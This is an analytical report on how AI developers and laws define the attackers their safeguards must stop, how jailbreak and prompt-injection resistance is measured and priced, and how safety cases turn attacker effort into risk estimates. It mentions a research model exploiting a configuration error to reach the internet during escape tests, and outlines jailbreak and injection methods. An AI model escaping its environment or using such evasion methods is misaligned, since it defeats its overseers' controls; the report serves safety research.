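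The Critical level for cybersecurity depends much less on the attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". If the model does the expert's work, assuming that the attacker is a novice no longer helps much. The threat model then has to rely on limiting who gets access and what they can get the model to do.

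In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside parties also test the protections against misuse.

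In some of its tests, OpenAI uses teams of its own models as attackers. They try to escape from the isolated computing environments where the company trains new models, or to reach the internet. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI did not claim afterwards that these environments were impossible to breach.

**Google DeepMind.** The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (April 2026), sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no further measures. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists the misuse risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. In the previous version, from September 2025, the threshold for weapons covered help to attackers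 with low to medium resources.

A retired virologist with a home laboratory and a small pension has few resources but far more than a basic technical background. That person fits Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's novice or the people in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. A rich business owner with a physics degree fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions but not Google DeepMind's. So when two companies both report that a model is below their threshold for weapons, they may have ruled out help to different people.

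### What the laws specify

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. It isn't surprising, then, that the laws leave much of the threat model to the companies.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to specifying an attacker. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluators to elicit at least as much capability from a model as the relevant misusers realistically could. If anyone can download a model's weights, criminals could fine-tune it, so a test that uses only ordinary prompts isn't enough.

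Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers their security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It has to include hostile governments only if the developer expects them to attack, and the developer must take into account its models' current and likely future capabilities.

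California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk mainly by its results, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. One type is a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't specify how much skill or money the person receiving that help has. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, but they define its capability thresholds themselves. The framework must also cover how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't specify how capable a thief they should assume.

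SB 53's reasonableness test applies to what developers say. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The claim "Our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" might therefore break this rule if the developer's own tests covered only novices. A claim limited to novices would be much easier to defend.

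The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide which attackers it was reasonable to plan for. The amended act is closer to California's. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has a similar act, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster identifies as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

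Companies may use one definition for the law and another for their own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, states that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. To interpret a claim that a model is "below the threshold", a reader needs to know which document the threshold comes from.

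### Letting the developer choose the attacker

The company making an attacker-relative claim also chooses the attacker, so it can leave out any attacker it finds too hard to stop. For example, Anthropic's log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026) records that one of its security standards had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, until the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders in May 2025.

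A company can also name a demanding attacker but not say how sure it must be of stopping them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found the new framework clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. OpenAI had specified the attacker (A in the general form of an attacker-relative claim), but the sections on safeguards mostly gave no level of assurance (p), so Stein-Perlman thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

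Defenders of the present system can reply that publication and audit limit this freedom. For example, outsiders know about the change to Anthropic's security standard from Anthropic's own log. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with the threat models it considered and its criteria for choosing them. If it removes anything from the public version, it must disclose that it has done so. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk "in absolute terms", meaning the total risk that remains, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

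Audits could do more, depending largely on what the auditor may question. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the results were good. An auditor with that task could confirm that a company had tested carefully against novices, but the task wouldn't involve asking why it hadn't tested against experts.

Anthropic's policy also provides for external reviewers who may criticise the reasoning of a Risk Report, and so presumably its choice of attacker. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments but can't make Anthropic change anything. The policy requires such a review only when a report both covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that matters to the overall assessment. Otherwise, Anthropic or its Long-Term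 Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, may choose to ask for one.

OpenAI has started something similar. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under arrangements that include rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

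Publishing the assumed attacker deals with the worst abuse, testing against one attacker and advertising protection against another, but it doesn't ensure that the published attacker is the one people should worry about. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, ideally for every relevant developer. That seems right, although outsiders would still need the developer's data to judge what attackers are doing.

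The table compares the attackers in each document. "Left out" means the stated standard doesn't require the developer to deal with those attackers, though other rules may.

| Document | Attacker assumed | Attackers left out | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Large organisations and states | Recommends a "strong argument"; expects to comply, without a guarantee |
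| Anthropic, novel weapons | Teams with good funding and staff | Developers under a credible safety regime, as regards theft of weights | Recommends that attackers be "unlikely to reliably" succeed |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any user, including state-backed teams, and insiders | The same developers, as regards theft of weights | The same, with no guarantee |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Novices at High; experts at Critical | At High, experts seeking a new weapon | Company policy; little on the level of assurance |
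| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | No particular skill, since the model does the work | Depends on who gets access | Company policy; calls for stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, weapons (September 2025 wording) | Attackers with low to medium resources | Attackers with high resources | Company policy; threshold is a "heightened risk" of severe harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Realistic misusers; for security, at least non-state outsiders and insiders | States, if the developer doesn't expect them | Commitment by developers that sign |
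| California's SB 53 | No stated skill or resources | Developer decides | Legal duty to publish a framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Largely for the developer's framework to settle | Depends on the framework | Legal duties; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

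## Red-teaming budgets: measuring what it costs to break a safeguard

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but how well Astra would hold up against a particular attacker also depends on how skilled they are, how often they can try and how long they are willing to keep trying. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who try repeatedly or reuse a jailbreak that worked before, but a single refusal rate can't show how well the model resists either kind.

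### From one attempt to many

If each attempt has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because the attacker fails overall only if all k attempts fail. A novice with p = 0.1%, whose chance is only 1% after ten attempts, has an even chance after 693 and a 63% chance after a thousand. A developer could truthfully advertise that the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, and a customer would still not know whether to expect a break-in this year.

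Astra's refusal rate shows how much the formula depends on attempts being independent. If every request had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead 8.5% of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeating a refused request would not work. The published percentage is consistent with both possibilities, and it covers only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers and monitoring around it.

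Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and they tend to try variations on one idea, so if the idea is bad, a thousand variations may all fail. The developer may also close the account after fifty suspicious requests or repair the weakness overnight.

One way to deal with this is to measure the whole curve instead of assuming its shape. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) object that a plain success rate ignores how much effort the attack took. They had an AI attacker try to get AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) to complete harmful tasks. The attacker could try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten messages per plan, and the researchers recorded which plan worked first. From this they draw a discovery curve, Dis(s), the probability that one of the first s plans has succeeded.

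They summarise the curve by adding up its values, Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10). Suppose two agents each give in on half the tasks within ten plans, so an ordinary success rate would be 50% for both. If the first agent always gives in to the first plan on those tasks, its total is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the other always gives in only at the tenth, its total is 0.5.

Attacks were much more successful with a larger budget in their experiments. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how fully an agent carried out the harmful tasks, Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 when it received a single request, 67.8 when the attacker could try five plans, and 72.7 with ten. Most of the increase came from the first five plans, and doubling the budget to ten added only 4.9 points.

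There is also no standard way to convert one kind of budget into another. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports success rates against 15 models for attacks made in one message and for attacks spread over a conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4. Against three Amazon models, the longer attacks succeeded less often than the single-message ones.

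### What a run of failures shows

Developers often want to report that a red team tried and found nothing. Statisticians use the "rule of three" for this case. If each attempt has a chance p of success, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%.

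If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, another thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A thousand failures therefore can't rule out that an attacker with the testers' budget would probably succeed.

To support a claim about an attacker, testers need to make many more attempts than the attacker can. Suppose the claim is that an attacker with k attempts succeeds at most 5% of the time. Then p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, has to be below about 0.051/k, and by the rule of three the testers need about 58 failed attempts for each one the attacker can make. That is nearly 600 failures for the novice with ten attempts and nearly 600,000 for an attacker with ten thousand.

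The rule also assumes that the testers drew their attempts at random from the attacks the real attacker would use. Trying a thousand keys in a lock doesn't show whether a drill would open it, and if the keys are nearly identical, it shows little about whether a different key would. Similarly, a run of failed attacks is evidence only about the kinds of attack tested.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

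Anthropic ran one of the largest published tests of this sort on its classifiers for blocking help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a model guarded by prototype classifiers. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

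The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to break the safeguard, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary therefore gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours". No participant got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none got more than six answered in similar detail to that model's.

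The six detailed answers about weapons show that the classifiers can fail. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice of goal by arguing that a non-expert needs reliable answers to nearly all of the questions that come up in a long technical process, and can't tell good answers from bad ones. This argument is reasonable for non-experts, but an expert who is stuck on one step might need only one answer.

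One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let users receive a little more text after the classifier flagged an answer as harmful. The researchers blamed the surrounding software, not the classifier. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, so a claim about the whole product has to include such errors.

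The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers refused 14%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved system, this time by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By the company's count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got it to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

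This refuted the absolute claim within days, but it is consistent with the earlier result. If the rule of three is applied to hours instead of attempts, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours suggests a rate below about one per 1,600 hours. One in 3,700 hours is well below that. If that had been the true rate, the first group would have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. The two systems were different, so nobody should pool the results, but the success in February wasn't a sign that the earlier test had been careless.

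This calculation wrongly treats all hours as interchangeable. Forty amateurs who each spend an hour will mostly try the same obvious things, whereas one expert who spends forty hours can build on what they learn as they go.

### How long an expert takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports how much working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems that were released six months apart and had safeguards against biological misuse. The earlier one took an expert 10 minutes to break and the later one over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers the experts got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

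Much of the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours arose because the expert could use an already public weakness against the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The 7 hours therefore measure how long it took to be the first to develop that attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop one, but a novice may be able to copy an existing attack.

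The figures also vary a lot within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies reported that one system took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, and a classifier trained to recognise biology doesn't help with fraud. A claim that a model "takes hours to jailbreak" should therefore name the subject. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

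AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. Across the models in a public contest to attack AI agents, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes good safeguards mainly to how much work the developer puts into them.

More recently, experts at AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

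OpenAI published a fuller account for the next model. *GPT-5.6*, the safety documentation for that family of models, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

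These testers had help that ordinary attackers don't get. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations and the exact wording of the rules it applied, and they could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal would presumably need longer, but AISI's figure alone isn't enough to work out how much longer. Still, for a safety test, giving testers too much information seems better than giving them too little, since at worst it will make a developer too cautious.

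Another weakness of expert time as a measure is that each figure may rest on a single success by a small team. A different expert might have taken two hours or twenty. We can compare 10 minutes with 7 hours safely enough, but the difference between 6 and 7 hours is too small to rely on when the subjects and the access also differ.

### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, has tried to express the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. In July 2026 it published a leaderboard that compares the safeguards of leading models under the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe building the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by choosing components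 that tend to work.

They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They tried the rest on a further 24 requests, and then on the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

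| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood all the attacks.

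About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so an attacker who did might do better.

The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's average spending per universal jailbreak found, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who tests attacks one at a time, checks the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This comes to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model.

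FAR.AI wrote in its announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The biology result contradicts this. The $24 price the announcement gives for Grok's cyber domain is again an average over all the jailbreaks found.

All these prices cover the charges for using the models but not the months of work spent building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal without the toolkit would pay.

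Timm and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the cost of a first success by multiplying the average price of one query by the number of queries needed to test an attack and the number of attacks a person would have to try. That last number depends on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool. They increase it if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

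There were no successes against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and dividing by zero would make the cost infinite. The researchers therefore use the rule of three and replace the zero with about 3. In a pool of 1,000 attacks, that is about one universal jailbreak in every 330, the highest plausible rate given the failures, at 95% confidence. Including the price of testing, the estimated cost is about $14,200.

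FAR.AI interprets this to mean that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will very likely have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. That is a little overstated, because the formula gives an average cost and a lucky attacker could spend less. If universal jailbreaks were as common as the bound allows, someone who spent a tenth of the $14,200 would have nearly a 10% chance of finding one.

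The bound is also consistent with many working jailbreaks. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 of them. The $14,200 reflects how much testing the researchers did and doesn't measure either model, which is why the same figure appears wherever they found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology. With ten times as many failed attacks, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards.

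The automatic scoring may also have missed some successful attacks. People checked a sample of the scores and found that it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score 76%, barely above the threshold. Grok and Gemini are therefore probably weaker than the table suggests. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the sample contained no successful attacks, so the check couldn't show how many the scoring would miss.

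FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance and excluded those that adapt to the model's responses, because running adaptive attacks against so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI made the same point in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, and said that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

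This limits what we can conclude from the $14,200 figure more than any of the statistics do. The figure is a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by drawing fixed attacks from FAR.AI's pool, but an attacker can use other methods. AISI's experts did so and repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in hours. The two results are compatible because AISI had privileged information and tested versions that OpenAI later repaired, while FAR.AI tested the released model with ready-made attacks. But a reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily misjudge how hard GPT-5.6 Sol is to jailbreak.

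*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports similar evidence for Anthropic's models. Researchers ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to make the models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguises fixed in advance almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. FAR.AI therefore tested these models mainly against the kind of attack they resist best.

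The leaderboard is better suited to its intended use, which is checking models against FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of these common attacks reliably gets useful help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking. Other companies already use defences that achieve this, such as separate filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, which shows that they are insecure against a cheap attack, though a pass would not show that a model is secure.

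### When the attacker adapts

The October 2025 study *The Attacker Moves Second* is the strongest evidence against relying on fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with over 500 participants, people beat all of the defences.

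The original researchers had tested their defences against attacks that other people developed before the defences existed, which wasn't necessarily dishonest. But real attackers see the defence, or at least how it responds, before deciding what to do. A test that doesn't allow for this measures only how well a defence handles attacks designed without knowledge of it.

The study is very good evidence against the absolute claim and against relying on any low attack success rate measured with fixed attacks alone. It is much weaker evidence about what a teenager with a chat window could do, and it does not show that every safeguard is worthless. Many of the 12 defences were research prototypes without the account monitoring and repair teams of a commercial service, and the generous computing budget was meant to show whether an attack was possible at all.

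**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user may be the victim. For example, an AI agent asked to summarise a user's inbox could follow a stranger's instructions and forward the user's private messages.

An attacker who puts hostile text on a popular website can get a thousand attempts by posting it once, because a thousand agents may visit the page. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying the text, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

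In 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest, with AISI's involvement, that tested 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This rough calculation is consistent with the contest results, in which nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

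Official bodies and developers have largely stopped promising a complete solution to prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be fully fixed, because language models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. Older kinds of software can keep the two apart. The centre advised organisations to limit the damage a hijacked system could do. The same month, OpenAI wrote about its web-browsing agent that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

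In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI considers it likely that "some such jailbreaks will exist for any model", and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. That is an attacker-relative claim, so the company should be judged by how much time and effort finding a jailbreak takes.

### AI attackers and the falling price of a search

AI systems now do much of this searching. One program can propose attacks while another scores the responses, and the process can run overnight on many machines. This replaces an expert's working hours with computing time, which is usually cheaper.

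Automated attempts can be much less likely to work than an expert's and still find jailbreaks for less money. Suppose an expert costs $200 an hour and tests ten ideas an hour, or $20 per idea, while a program tests ideas for 20 cents each. If the program's ideas are ten times less likely to work, it still finds a jailbreak for a tenth of the money. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, a random attack was about twelve times less likely than an expert-guided one to be a universal jailbreak, so random search would be cheaper if each attack cost less than a twelfth as much to create and test.

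In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's leaderboard excludes this method and other attacks that search by querying the target.

Developers can run the same kind of search before release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips to look for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost $700,000, nearly 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. The best jailbreak OpenAI found hardly affected the model's abilities. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking turned on, it completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, 0%.

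This last figure is for one attack that OpenAI already knew about. AISI's experts kept finding others on a far smaller budget. Spending heavily on one kind of search evidently doesn't replace searching in a different way.

Automated attackers have one disadvantage: they make many requests. If a search takes 100,000 requests and the developer's monitoring flags one in a thousand, the search will raise about a hundred alarms. The attacker then has to pay for new accounts and hide the connection between them, so the attack costs more than the computing time. The prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard don't include these extra costs, because the researchers measured whether the safeguards blocked an answer, not whether a developer would have caught the person asking.

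Any measurement of how hard a safeguard is to break also needs a date. The 7 hours that AISI reported in 2025 were the working time of a skilled person using that year's tools. The same safeguard may take less time to break once better attack software is available, even if nobody changes the model. So a developer who uses such a figure in a safety case, to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, has to keep repeating the test.

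## Safety cases: from attacker effort to acceptable risk

A developer may know that an expert needs seven hours to break a model's safeguards and still not know whether to release the model. Seven hours of work might deter nearly everyone who would misuse it, or hardly anyone. That decision depends on how many such people there are, how long they would keep trying and how much harm one of them could do. Developers can use a safety case to reach a release decision from the seven-hour figure.

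### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety Cases* that six UK industries use them.

An engineer arguing that a level crossing is safe might make the top claim that it will cause less than one death in a thousand years. Sub-claims support the top claim, for example that the barriers come down before every train and that drivers can see them at night. The engineer backs each sub-claim with evidence, such as a log of 50,000 closures without a failure. A reviewer then looks for *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they proved justified. For example, the log might cover only days when the mains power was working. The engineer must then answer the doubt, perhaps by testing the backup battery, or make a weaker claim.

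Clymer and colleagues define an AI safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable threshold. They give 0.1% as an example threshold and recommend lower ones for worse catastrophes. The developer describes the whole system, including staff and monitoring software, and lists the outcomes it must avoid. The developer then defends its assumptions about where the system will operate, splits the system into parts, and estimates the risk from each part alone and from parts acting together.

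They sort the arguments a developer can use into four types:

| Type | What the developer argues | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Ability |
| Control | Restrictions around the model, such as monitoring, would prevent one | Safeguards, and whether anyone is able to evade them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended, for example by resisting jailbreaks | Behaviour, including safeguards trained into the model |
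| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe | The advisers' reliability |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in the order of the table as models become more capable. None of them requires an absolute claim. Even for an inability argument, the red team only has to be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding ways to cause harm, and the conclusion is only that a catastrophe is improbable.

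### From red-team hours to a risk figure

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model can already help people cause large-scale harm. The developer can't use an inability argument, so it has to argue that safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold T, which it might measure in expected deaths or financial damage per year. The aim is to make the model about as safe as a less capable one with no safeguards.

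The assumed attacker is a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience, and has less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer trains the model to refuse, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and bans suspicious accounts. It checks users' identities, which makes it hard for banned users to open new accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could afford, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it knows about.

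To measure attacker effort, experts write a set of requests that represent the path to harm. Each red-teamer then tries to get as many of them answered as possible, in any order. The developer scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model would give. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to requests answered.

The red-teamers should be better than novices at evading safeguards and have at least as much money and information. The developer pays them for successes and avoids hiring people who own shares in the company. Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer leaves their accounts open. A separate team estimates how much time they would have lost to bans, and the developer adds it to their total. The developer then combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the hours tested.

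**Estimating the harm.** The developer also needs the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the expected damage from each success, *D*. Two curves complete the model: *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts, short and long. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds, which the developer compares with T. (As printed, the paper's equation for the world without the model uses the success curve for the unrestricted model. This looks like a slip, because the definitions call for the curve without any AI assistant.)

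The red team's results change *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker would send Q requests a week to the unrestricted model, so that *r* requests take *r*/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(*r*) weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success that much later:

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/Q + E(*r*)) = *p*_unrestricted(*r*/Q)

In this model, safeguards delay attackers but never stop one who is willing to spend the extra time. They reduce harm only because some attackers give up before they succeed.

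An attacker-relative claim limits each attacker's chance of success. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model instead averages that chance over attackers with different amounts of patience and multiplies the result by the number of attempts.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hundred people a year start a project that would cause $100 million of damage if it succeeded. The project takes 60 weeks without the model and 10 weeks with an unrestricted version of it. People who finish have a 5% chance of success, and people who stop early have none. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 10 weeks, for a total of 20.

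If 10% of the remaining attackers give up each week, about 12% (0.9²⁰) are still working after 20 weeks, and the expected damage is about $61 million a year. Without the model, about 0.2% would last the 60 weeks needed, and the expected damage would be about $0.9 million a year. The model therefore adds about $60 million a year in expected damage.

The developer now improves its classifiers so that evading them takes 20 weeks instead of 10:

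| Attackers who give up each week | Harm added per year, 10 weeks to evade | Harm added per year, 20 weeks to evade | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $20 million | 66% |
| 5% | $156 million | $84 million | 46% |
| 2% | $185 million | $124 million | 33% |

Doubling the evasion cost removes two-thirds of the added harm if attackers are impatient but only one-third if they are patient. With T at $50 million, the developer could release the improved model only if the first row were right.

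Halving the evasion time to 5 weeks would raise the $60 million estimate of added harm by 70%. Doubling the number of attackers, the damage or the 5% chance of success would double the estimate. It is most sensitive to the give-up rate, and halving that from 10% to 5% would multiply the estimate by 2.6. This is because attackers can give up in any of the project's 20 weeks, whereas the evasion time accounts for only half of them.

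These comparisons assume each input is equally likely to be off by a factor of two. If experts knew the give-up rate to within a factor of two but could be wrong about the damage by a factor of ten, the damage estimate would be the bigger source of error.

Some cases don't need this calculation. In this example, the unrestricted model saves an attacker 50 weeks, so a sensible attacker wouldn't use the model if evading the safeguards took longer than that. Clymer and colleagues accept that experts could make that judgement directly, and they intend the uplift model for less obvious cases.

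### When the estimate gets worse

A jailbreak posted online could reduce the effort needed to evade the safeguards to almost nothing overnight. The imaginary developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T. After release, the red team keeps testing and looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets as attackers would. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed T, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

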